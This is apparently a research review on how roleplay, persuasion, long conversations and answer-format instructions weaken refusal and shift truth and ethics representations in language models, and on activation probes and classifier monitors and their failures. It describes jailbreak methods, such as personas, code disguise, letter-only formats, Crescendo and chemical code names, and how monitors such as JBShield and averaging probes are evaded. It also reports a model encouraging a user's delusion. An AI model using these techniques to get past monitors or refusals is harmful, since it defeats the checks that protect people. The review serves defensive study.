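The researchers computed the two directions at the same positions as Zhao and colleagues, and a second pair from the first 32 tokens of the reply. For harm, they subtracted the average for benign replies from the average for harmful ones, and for refusal they subtracted the average for harmful replies from the average for refusals. To obtain harmful replies, they ablated the model's refusal direction. These are the readings for Llama 3.1 8B at layer 27, where the directions for harm and refusal are nearly at right angles:

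| Jailbreak | Harm, before the reply | Refusal, before the reply | Harm, during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewriting | Lower than for benign requests | High | High |
| Disguise as code | Close to benign | Close to benign | Moderate |

The persona result agrees with the roleplay experiment, since the model registers harm at the end of the message but its refusal signal is weak. With rewriting, the model apparently represented the requests as less harmful than ordinary benign ones, which *HARC* attributes to their resemblance to educational or safety-related material. The refusal reading was still high, but the model answered. So a high reading along the refusal direction at a late layer is not enough to produce a refusal.

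In Qwen 2.5 7B, the code jailbreak also looked benign before the reply. The persona and rewriting jailbreaks both gave moderate to high readings on the two directions at the layer shown, so the contrast between these jailbreaks is clearest in Llama.

The model's recognition of harm returned as it wrote its reply. Harm readings were similar to those for ordinary harmful requests in replies to the persona and rewriting jailbreaks, but weaker in replies to the code jailbreaks. The refusal signal also recovered for persona and rewriting, but *HARC* argues that it recovered too late, because the model had already committed to complying.

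The recovery may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers took the reading for each kind of jailbreak at the token where it peaked. It also doesn't show that the model detected the harm from the start. A model that missed the harm in a disguised request may be responding to the plainer text it has just written.

### When the request itself changes

Chowdhury and colleagues found that the harm contrast survived at the request, while *HARC* found that rewriting and code suppressed recognition. These findings are consistent if jailbreaks can work in different ways. Chowdhury and colleagues kept the words of the request, whereas rewriting and code replaced them. By the test of input, process and use of output, a low harm reading for a rewritten request need not mean that context has penetrated the recognition of harm, since an encapsulated process could also give a low reading when the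 words it receives have changed.

Such a process could still be wrong. Failing to recognize harmful content written in code would be a serious weakness, but shielding the process from context would not help, because the code is in the text it has to assess. The process would need to interpret code better.

Earlier measurements mix these cases together. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) measured the harm reading at the end of the whole instruction for many kinds of jailbreak, and found that successful ones lowered it in most models. The effect was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B, both early chat models. Poems and distracting extra tasks lowered the reading most, but they did not succeed most often. So other changes, such as a weaker link between recognition and refusal, must also help jailbreaks succeed.

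Zhao and colleagues applied their cluster test to jailbreaks that used meaningless suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. At the last template token, the activations were generally closer to those for requests the model accepts. At the end of the instruction, the activations stayed clearly on the harmful side for only some kinds of jailbreak.

When used as a classifier, the harmfulness clusters labelled 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2 as harmful. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, caught 17.8%. So for most of these prompts, Qwen2's activations still marked the request as harmful even though the model complied. For the remaining quarter, the result can't show whether persuasion changed how the model judged the request or only made its wording look safer.

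Fine-tuning can also separate recognition from refusal. Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions and found that this hardly changed the harmfulness signal. Recognition therefore seems more stable than refusal under both jailbreaks and fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning result isn't evidence for or against encapsulation.

### An instruction to answer with a letter

Roleplay and persuasion give the model something like a reason to comply. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary instruction about answer format, which gives no such reason, can also suppress refusal.

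The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models received each question in its original form, with four options and an instruction to reply with only a letter, and in an open-ended form without the options. They almost never refused the multiple-choice form, even for questions they usually refused in the open-ended form. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they tended to refuse when open-ended as on questions they never refused.

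To see at which layers the models' replies formed, the researchers used each layer's activations to estimate the probabilities of possible next tokens. When Llama answered open-ended questions, the probability of "I", the usual first word of its refusals, rose gradually from about layer 11. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of "I" stayed near zero, and that of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18.

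For open-ended questions that Llama usually refused, its activations at layer 11 had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, the similarity was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts. Part of this gap could come from the system messages, which also differed between the two formats.

A further experiment showed that the cause was the instruction to reply with only a letter. When the prompt contained the question and its options but no instruction about the form of the answer, the probability that Llama would begin its answer with "I" was about 0.5 for questions it usually refused. Adding the instruction reduced this to about 0.05. The instruction worked equally well in the system message and in the user's message, and in three different wordings. Describing the task as a multiple-choice question without requiring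 a letter left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52.

Epifantsev and colleagues interpret this as competition between choosing a letter and refusing. To test this, they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, this reduced the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised that of "I" from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. So the heads compete with refusal, but disabling them restored only about a tenth of the probability that "I" had without the instruction.

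The format instruction had the same effect on Qwen3, but disabling heads did not restore refusal. The difference in similarity to the refusal direction was also small and based on few refused questions. The study didn't measure the harmfulness direction, so it doesn't show whether the models still represented the questions as dangerous.

The result supports the idea that refusal is partly a choice of opening words. An instruction to answer with a single letter leaves no room for "I cannot help with that", even if the model would otherwise decline. But in Llama the refusal direction was already weaker at layer 11, before the model had selected a letter, so the instruction seems to affect more than the final choice of word.

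The instruction also contains no information about whether a question is dangerous, so its effect on refusal is more like that of Betty's migraine than that of persuasion. A refusal process could be unaffected by any argument about harm and still fail because another task determined how the reply began.

### Where context gets in

In these models, context can change the decision to refuse. The evidence is strong for persona and roleplay prompts, where different methods support the same conclusion. The harm contrast at the request is about as large when the model complies as when it refuses, and changing what a few attention heads carry to the start of the reply changes the answer. It is less clear why the model then fails to refuse. The information about harm may be too weak by the time it reaches the start of the reply, or the instruction to play a part may override it. Nearly all of these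 measurements come from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the findings may not apply to the largest current systems.

Recognition is more robust, though not completely. Roleplay text before the request weakened the harm contrast in recognition by only about a fifth to a quarter. The failures on rewritten and disguised requests don't show whether context can penetrate recognition, because the requests themselves changed.

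The roleplay experiment was also a fairly easy test of recognition. The role and task in its wrappers gave the model a reason to write the answer but little reason to believe the answer was harmless. A harder test would precede the request with a detailed but false argument that it is safe. Context might also have more effect when it builds up over a long conversation than when it comes in a single prompt.

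## How conversation and persuasion change representations of truth and ethics

A false argument that a request is safe may succeed by changing what a model represents as true, and a moral argument may succeed by changing what it represents as right. Such arguments often take more than one message. Causal masking gives little protection in a long conversation, because the model can attend to everything said earlier when it processes each new question and answer.

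In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked representations of truth through whole conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

### Directions for factuality and ethics

The researchers collected yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and balanced them so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. Because they supplied the answers themselves, they could see how the model represented false answers it would not have given.

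They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to find the direction that best separated factual from non-factual answers. They found an ethics direction the same way, using questions about right and wrong.

To track these directions over a conversation, they calculated a margin score:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the non-factual one. φ is the classifier's score for an answer, which is higher the more factual the answer appears. Suppose there are two questions. With nothing else in the prompt, the factual answers score 3 and 1, and the non-factual answers score −2 and −1, so the margin is (3 + 2) + (1 + 1) = 7. After a conversation, the factual answers score −1 and 0, and the non-factual answers score 2 and 1. The margin is now (−1 − 2) + (0 − 1) = −4, which means the classifier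 scores the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

Lampinen and colleagues first tried a short script in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model then gives two wrong answers, one of which places the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The factuality margin fell sharply after the announcement and became negative after the two wrong answers. The ethics margin also reversed. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99% to 12%.

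This does not necessarily mean that the model had changed what it represented as true. Developers train chatbots to answer truthfully, so in ordinary prompts the expected answer is also the true one. A direction that represented only the expected answer would therefore separate true from false until a game made the expected answer false.

The researchers therefore trained a new factuality direction on questions asked both with and without the opposite-day script. To fit both sets, the direction had to mark the true answer as factual even when the game called for the false one. They did not report a similar direction for ethics, so their ethics result depends on the kind of direction they suspected of tracking expected answers.

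### Reversal on the topic of the conversation

The new direction still reversed in two longer conversations, which Lampinen and colleagues replayed to Gemma as though it had written the chatbot's lines. In one, from an earlier paper that one of the researchers co-wrote, the chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, the chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

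By the end of each conversation, the margin for questions about its topic was negative, while the margin for generic facts had roughly held. Gemma's accuracy followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | Not tested |
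| Chakras | 78% | Not tested | 0% |

The change was selective in a way that made sense given the content of the conversation. If the direction represents truth, this is cognitive penetration in Pylyshyn's sense rather than a general disturbance from having more text in the prompt.

Replaying a script might be an unfair test, because Gemma might never have written those replies itself. The researchers therefore repeated the consciousness conversation but had Gemma write its own replies, changing the user's messages only where those replies required it. The representations reversed in much the same way.

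Stories had much less effect than the conversations. A story about a civilisation living inside the sun barely moved the margin for questions about it. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the model under test had more effect. So a large amount of text on a topic isn't enough to cause the reversal. It seems to matter whether the text presents the claims as fiction or as the model's own position.

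The reversal was present at the earliest layers where the researchers could reliably read factuality, roughly a third of the way through the model, and persisted through the later layers. They therefore found no early stage at which the model represented the true answer as factual before context overrode it, though one could exist in a form their classifier did not detect.

Gemma 3 12B showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, possibly because it makes less use of long prompts. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result but answered the consciousness questions at about chance level even without a conversation, so the researchers could not use it for the remaining tests.

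### Changed beliefs, a changed role or a misnamed direction

Lampinen and colleagues prefer the explanation that the activations reflect the role the model is currently playing, though the simplest reading is that the conversation changed its representation of what is true. To test their explanation, they used a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The factuality readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. In another test, they extended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers. This moved the readings substantially, but not fully, back towards the truth.

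The role explanation fits a broader account of chatbots. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A question such as "Do you experience qualia?" might be about whichever character is speaking, so the correct answer within the role would change with the character. The role explanation can't account for a reversal on questions about the world, such as whether chakras have the powers the conversation attributes to them.

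Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that role-play alone changes truth readings very little. They told Llama 3.3 70B to act as historical figures such as Charles Darwin, and compared false claims the figure would have believed (for Darwin, that a "luminiferous aether" carries light) with false claims he or she would have rejected. The model played the characters convincingly, but its activations still placed both kinds of claim close together. The claims the figure would have believed scored slightly higher relative to the others for all 15 characters.

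Sturgeon and colleagues also found a direction for what the character would endorse, which was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. The model could therefore represent a character's opinions separately from the facts. This is evidence against the idea that every truth direction really represents the current role's opinions.

The two studies used different models and classifiers, but their prompts also differed, which may explain the results. An instruction to be Darwin contains no argument for the aether, whereas in the chakras conversation the model's own lines repeatedly endorsed the claims in question. Neither study used the other's prompts, so it isn't clear how much this difference matters.

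A more sceptical reading is that these directions never represented truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested truth classifiers on sentences with and without a premise. Classifiers should respond to relevant premises. For example, if a picture shows children playing in water, the children are more likely to be wet. But the classifiers' outputs often changed even when the premise was unrelated or consisted of random characters.

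Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that some truth directions within one model are more general than others. Classifiers trained on one of five kinds of truth, such as logical or empirical truth, worked well on the other four, but did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A classifier trained on all the kinds of data together detected sycophantic lies too. So a classifier may fail in a new context because it learned too narrow a direction, rather than because the model lacks a general representation of truth.

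This might also apply to Lampinen and colleagues' direction, which they trained to withstand one game. Training on many conversations might yield a direction that doesn't reverse. To distinguish a change of role from a change in what the model represents as true, researchers would need to find a second reading that stays accurate while the first one reverses. Developers could try to base refusals on that reading if it exists, but if it doesn't, there is no stable judgement of truth to protect.

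*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that ablating the attention heads that carry a user's opinion into the answer substantially reduces sycophancy, while leaving factual accuracy largely intact. In the cases where ablation removed the sycophancy, the correct answer was apparently still available to the model. The study also found that the mechanism depends on the form the user's influence takes, so a long conversation may work differently from a single stated opinion.

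Lampinen and colleagues read the activations after the answer had appeared, so they could not test whether those activations caused it. In a separate experiment, they steered the model before it answered, along a direction that normally made it say "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it say "no" more often to questions on that topic, but after the consciousness conversation the effect of steering was largely unchanged. So an intervention or monitor that works in short prompts may fail in some conversations.

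### Drift away from the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model has moved from its usual role, using three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged its activations over the replies. They then subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the model's ordinary replies. The resulting direction, the assistant axis, has the usual assistant at one end and more theatrical characters at the other.

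Steering a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on another identity. When told to act as an economist, Qwen 3 32B normally still identified itself as a language model, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 exchanges. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy or probed the nature of AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. So the drift may come less from the model gradually losing the assistant role than from a series of messages that each call for a different role. These explanations are hard to separate because what a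 user writes next depends on the conversation so far.

Positions further from the assistant end correlated with more harmful answers to a later request, at about 0.4 to 0.5. But distance from the assistant doesn't measure a model's values. The angel and demon personas are about equally far away, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping, which sets a minimum position along the axis:

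$$h' = h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here h is the activation, v is the assistant axis scaled to length one, and τ is the minimum allowed value along that axis. Suppose τ is 5. If an activation measures 3 along the axis, the smaller of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the measurement to 5. If the activation measures 7, the smaller value is 0 and the formula changes nothing, whereas ordinary steering would have pushed both activations.

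Lu and colleagues applied the cap at several neighbouring layers in the two larger models. Without it, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of prompts that assigned a harmful persona. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. With that reduction, a model that had given harmful answers to 80% of these prompts would still give them to about a third. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum using these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts.

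The cap also helped in long conversations that involved no jailbreak. In one, a simulated user became convinced they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness, and Qwen encouraged them even after they mentioned their family was worried. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with the cap, Qwen was more cautious and did not support the delusion.

Capping keeps context from pushing the activation below a minimum in one direction, but it doesn't encapsulate the model's judgement. Text can still move the activation freely above that minimum and in every other direction. A model can also give a bad answer while remaining in its usual role.

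### Harm over several turns

In a Crescendo attack, which doesn't use role-play, the user starts with harmless questions and builds on the model's answers until it writes something it would have refused to write if asked directly. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined five successful attacks on Llama 3 8B and on a version with extra training against jailbreaks.

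The researchers trained probes on single exchanges to classify each token of a reply as harmful or benign, with over 99% accuracy on new examples. They then kept the final harmful reply of a conversation fixed and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model had. The probes usually classified far more of the reply as harmful when the model had only the last exchange than when it also had earlier ones. The largest drop usually came from adding back just one earlier exchange. With the whole conversation present, the reply's tokens looked more benign than harmful.

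Putting the whole history into a single user message gave nearly identical readings, so the text alone was enough to produce them. As with Gemma's replayed conversations, it made little difference whether the earlier answers counted as the model's own.

Recognition of harm fell further here than in the single-prompt roleplay experiments, where most of the harm contrast remained, but the results are not directly comparable because those experiments measured the request and this one measured the reply. The probes were also trained only on single exchanges. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not compare the attacks with harmless conversations of the same length followed by the same reply, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the content of the attack. Five conversations are also too few to show how common the effect is.

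### Stated positions and actions

Changes inside a model matter most if they affect what it says and does. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. They also tested how the models acted when given tools or options that implied a position. For example, a model that supported veganism might choose a vegan restaurant.

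For debate and persuasion, the questions came from moral dilemmas and from requests that one model would accept and another would refuse. The discussions lasted ten rounds. For reading, the researchers used 51 political questions and texts of up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. The table gives the share of positions that changed, first as the model stated them and then as its actions implied them. The persuasion column is for attempts that relied on presenting information:

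| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% / 41% | 73% / 43% | 14% / 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% / 40% | 27% / 38% | 18% / 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% / 24% | 38% / 25% | 12% / 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% / 18% | 24% / 19% | 7% / 16% |

Grok 4, which the researchers tested only on reading and research, changed 27% of its stated political positions after reading. When models did their own web research, their stated positions changed less, by 2% to 11%. In the persuasion experiments, stated positions changed mostly in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

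The changes after reading did not depend much on the passages most closely related to the question. Geng and colleagues found the sentences closest in meaning to each political question and replaced up to 200 of them with a redaction marker. The changes grew in some cases and shrank in others, with no consistent pattern. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific information about a topic. This would make filtering difficult, because a text could still influence the model on an issue after a developer removed every sentence about it.

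These percentages don't measure a loss of safety, because a model could change from accepting a harmful request to refusing it, or the reverse, and Claude often persuaded its partner that a request was dangerous. The main results also combine these requests with the moral dilemmas, so they don't show how often models changed their positions on the dilemmas alone.

Geng and colleagues' before-and-after percentages also do not subtract the changes that would have occurred without persuasion. In a later experiment, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked small models for their position on a controversial topic before and after a persuasive message, and again after eight unrelated questions. GPT-4.1 nano changed its position and kept the new one in 63% to 69% of trials with persuasion, but also in 52% of trials without it. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 87% of trials without persuasion, more often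 than with any of the persuasive techniques. Larger models may be steadier.

### Persuasion before an unrelated task

Jeong and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether persuasion affects an agent's later work on an unrelated task. For example, an agent might encounter an argument about online privacy and then research diabetes treatments. They compared a persuasive argument, neutral text with the same number of turns, and no added text. In the first two conditions, the agent also had to restate a position and commit to it. In all three, it then wrote code or did web research.

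The persuaded and neutral groups differed, but the group with no added text makes the difference hard to interpret:

| Average per task | No added text | Neutral text | Persuasive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on web research | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Web searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Time spent coding | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |

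Compared with neutral text, persuasion increased research time by 56% and the number of websites by 16%. But on most of these measures, the persuaded agents behaved much like agents that had received no text, while the agents given neutral text differed from both groups. The neutral text may therefore have caused much of the difference.

The effect was also similar whether or not the agent had changed its position, and agents that were easier to persuade did not show reliably larger effects. So the experiment is good evidence that earlier, unrelated text can affect an agent's work, but weak evidence that a change in belief causes this.

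In another test, the researchers skipped the persuasion and stated that the agent believed or disbelieved a claim. Agents assigned the belief made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for those assigned disbelief and 4.3 for a neutral group. The content of an assigned position can therefore affect unrelated work. But the statement came immediately before the task, so the result doesn't show that a position acquired earlier in a conversation would have the same effect.

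### Evidence about values

Nearly all the evidence from inside models concerns factual claims. The evidence on ethics is the reversal on opposite day, which may only have tracked the answers that the game required. An ethics direction may also partly represent something more general, such as whether a statement is the kind that people approve of. Ying and colleagues included ethical statements, such as "I told the jury the correct information", among their five kinds of truth. Classifiers trained on factual statements could tell acceptable from unacceptable conduct, and classifiers trained on conduct could tell true statements from false ones.

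The behavioural evidence is stronger. Besides Geng and colleagues' study of moral dilemmas, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) examined how models' preferences between countries depend on the setting in which a developer deploys them. Changing the setting produced a statistically significant difference in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10%. The setting still mattered when the researchers repeated the experiment with the alternative wording, so the effect does not come from one phrasing.

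A model's preferences can change between settings without its values changing. A model with fixed values could reasonably choose differently when advising an aid agency than when advising an investor, because the two jobs call for different choices. To distinguish a change in values from a change in role, researchers could train an ethics direction that stays stable when the expected answer changes, then track it through a conversation in which a user argues that something cruel is right.

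## Monitors that read activations or check text from outside

A model may represent a request as harmful and comply anyway, so developers add monitors that can block its reply. Some are probes that read the model's activations. Others are separate language models that read the prompt, the reply or both. A monitor is encapsulated if the text around a request cannot change how it classifies that request.

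### A fixed rule and changing activations

A linear probe turns an activation x into a probability that the text is harmful:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The weights w and the offset b come from training, and σ converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. The monitor raises an alarm when p passes a threshold.

Suppose a linear probe has weights w = (2, 0) and bias b = −3. An activation of (3, 1) scores 3, which gives a probability of 0.95. If a story before the request changes the activation to (1, 4), the score falls to −1 and the probability to 0.27. If the story changes it to (3, 9), the score is still 3. Tsatsos (2026) explains in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that moving an activation at right angles to w does not change the probe's score.

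A probe's rule is encapsulated because no prompt can change its weights w or bias b, but its evidence is not, because the prompt determines the activations x. The factuality readings in Gemma's long conversations reversed even though the probe's rule stayed fixed.

Context can also interfere with how a probe combines its scores for many tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of attacks in short prompts. It missed 99% when the prompts also contained whole code repositories and ran to as many as about a million tokens.

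Averaging explains most of this failure. If each of a request's 100 tokens scores 5 and each of 9,900 tokens of code scores −1, the whole prompt averages −0.94. Kramár and colleagues also tried a linear probe that kept a running average and used its highest value. It missed only 2% of the long attacks, so the evidence of harm was still present at the request. But it also flagged 14% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the probe that averaged the whole prompt.

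Their preferred probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. The researchers trained it only on short prompts, yet it missed fewer long attacks (3%) than short ones (9%) and flagged about 1% of harmless long prompts. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

If a monitor uses the highest score from any window, an argument that follows a harmful request can't cancel an alarm the request has already caused. This holds in models with causal masking, where later text can't change the scores of earlier windows, so it can raise the maximum but never lower it. Text before the request can still prevent the alarm, and harm spread over several messages may never produce one high score. The preferred probe missed 26% of attacks that escalated over several turns.

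### What a probe learns to recognise

A probe could also resist context because it responds to something simpler than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were over 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they were trained on. On two other collections of harmful requests, the probes recognised at most 43%, and in some cases almost none.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had apparently learned the phrasing typical of the harmful datasets. On the original data, a simple classifier that counted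 words and short phrases did about as well as the probes.

Better training data can improve probes. Tsatsos trained probes on pairs of prompts that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A probe that responds to phrasing may give the same result in every context and still detect harm poorly.

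### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned their cluster test into a monitor called Latent Guard, which reads the activation at the last token of the user's instruction. If the request looks harmful, the system can cut off the reply. The monitor can also identify harmless requests that the model refused by mistake.

Latent Guard reads the model's activations before the assistant-start tokens. Activations at those tokens mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so a jailbreak that weakens only the refusal signal leaves the signal Latent Guard uses intact. This probably explains much of its lead (75% against 17.8%) over Llama Guard 3, which reads only the text, on persuasive prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2.

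Causal masking does not protect this reading, because the argument is in the same instruction as the request. The result is evidence that the harmfulness signal in one model often persists despite persuasive arguments, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. Latent Guard also can't detect harmfulness that the model doesn't represent. In *HARC*'s measurements, requests disguised as code looked almost benign before the reply began.

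The harmfulness signal also hardly changed under fine-tuning to accept harmful instructions, and Tsatsos found similar stability under ordinary training. He trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to the chat and reasoning models derived from those base models. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUC on the paired prompts changed by no more than 0.03. In the reasoning models, the rotation alone should have reduced the separation between the two classes to 82–86% of the maximum, but the probes kept 88–98%, apparently because the direction had rotated partly towards dimensions in which the prompts hardly vary.

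These results suggest that a developer can keep using a monitor after updating the model, and that a monitor may keep working after someone has trained the model to stop refusing. They don't show how context affects a monitor.

### JBShield and a detector built from its failures

JBShield, another activation monitor, checks a prompt's activations for two concepts, each represented by a direction. One direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the other separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. JBShield flags a prompt only if both readings are high. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) re-examined it using Llama 3 8B.

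People who know how an activation monitor works can sometimes evade it. JBShield detected 77% to 100% of prompts from nine standard kinds of jailbreak, but almost none of the jailbreaks that Derya and Sunar designed against it. Recalibrating it with 10 to 50 examples did not solve the problem. JBShield also had an advantage on the standard jailbreaks, because it uses a separate jailbreak direction for each kind of attack and so assumes that the defender knows which kind to expect.

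Derya and Sunar then built a detector called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions, which gives 15 numbers. It then calculates how unusual this combination is, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d^2 = (f - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)$$

Here f is the list of 15 readings, μ is the average list for a set of ordinary prompts, and Σ records how much each reading varies and which readings vary together. Suppose there are only two readings, each with a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both readings are one unit above average, d² is about 1. If one is a unit above average and the other a unit below, d² is 20, because that combination is rare even though neither reading is unusual by itself.

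Context disturbs the refusal direction, and RTV uses this disturbance as evidence of a jailbreak. Latent Guard, by contrast, is designed to use a reading that jailbreaks don't change. RTV needs only plain harmful and harmless prompts for calibration, not examples of jailbreaks.

RTV's AUC was 0.99 against the prompts that had defeated JBShield. When Derya and Sunar designed new prompts against RTV, 7% succeeded. RTV detected every example of five of the nine standard attacks when the threshold was set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, but it detected only 58% of fluent prompts that another language model had written and refined, compared with 77% for JBShield. Fluent prompts seem to produce activations close to those of harmless requests, so there is less disturbance to detect. RTV's results come from only one small model.

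### A probe with a memory

The monitors above read a prompt at a few positions or combine scores by a simple formula. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which instead keeps a small running summary and updates it at each token. The probe reads activations from Beam, a Reflection AI model with about 500 billion parameters. Earlier text can therefore affect the probe's output through both Beam's attention and the running summary.

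The researchers trained the probe on more than a million labelled pieces of agents' work, each containing a request, an action or an explanation. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. It detected 93.1% of harmful pieces in new sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 reading the text. In one session, the user presented destroying a company's financial records as a routine step in closing an account. The probe flagged both the request and the model's work on it, while Kimi K3 flagged neither.

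The comparison gives the probe an advantage because its training data and the test labels came from the same labelling process, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow. Three text classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless isolated requests better than the probe did at low false-alarm rates.

Both kinds of monitor became less accurate as more text preceded the piece they were judging. Alfano and colleagues point out that early and late pieces also differed in content, so length may not be the cause. A test of length alone would place the same harmful request after harmless sessions of different lengths.

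### Classifiers that see only the reply

A separate classifier does not depend on the activations of the model it guards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe a system in which one language model classifies the prompt and another classifies the reply. Their training starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, one rule allows explanations of high-school chemistry and another blocks help with buying restricted chemicals. Another model writes training examples for each rule, and the researchers add translations, paraphrases and known kinds of jailbreak.

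The second classifier never sees the prompt. It estimates after each token whether the full reply will be harmful, and can stop the reply partway through. Let V(x, y) be its verdict on reply y to prompt x. Then

$$V(x, y) = V(x', y) \quad \text{for all } x, x' \text{ and } y$$

For a fixed reply, the classifier's verdict does not depend on the prompt. This property is called noninterference, and it holds because of how the system is built. Any argument or story a user puts in the prompt can affect the verdict only by changing what the model writes.

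Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The prototype refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use, so the researchers built a more practical version. In automated tests, that version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unprotected model. It raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The main red-teaming exercise did not test this version, so it doesn't show how well a system with so few added refusals resists human attackers.

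### Judging a reply with its prompt

Isolation also deprives the classifier of information it needs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users got past the two classifiers by having the model write replies whose meaning depended on the prompt. For example, if the prompt assigns harmless names to dangerous chemicals, the reply may read like a recipe for food. Sharma and colleagues had trained the first classifier to block prompts that set up a code, but it missed some.

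The remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt. This classifier can identify what the harmless names stand for, but its verdict is no longer independent of the prompt. A user could include arguments meant for the classifier as well as the model, and because the classifier is itself a transformer, nothing in its architecture prevents those arguments from affecting it. Its protection comes from training on a single task and from not having to play a role or satisfy the user.

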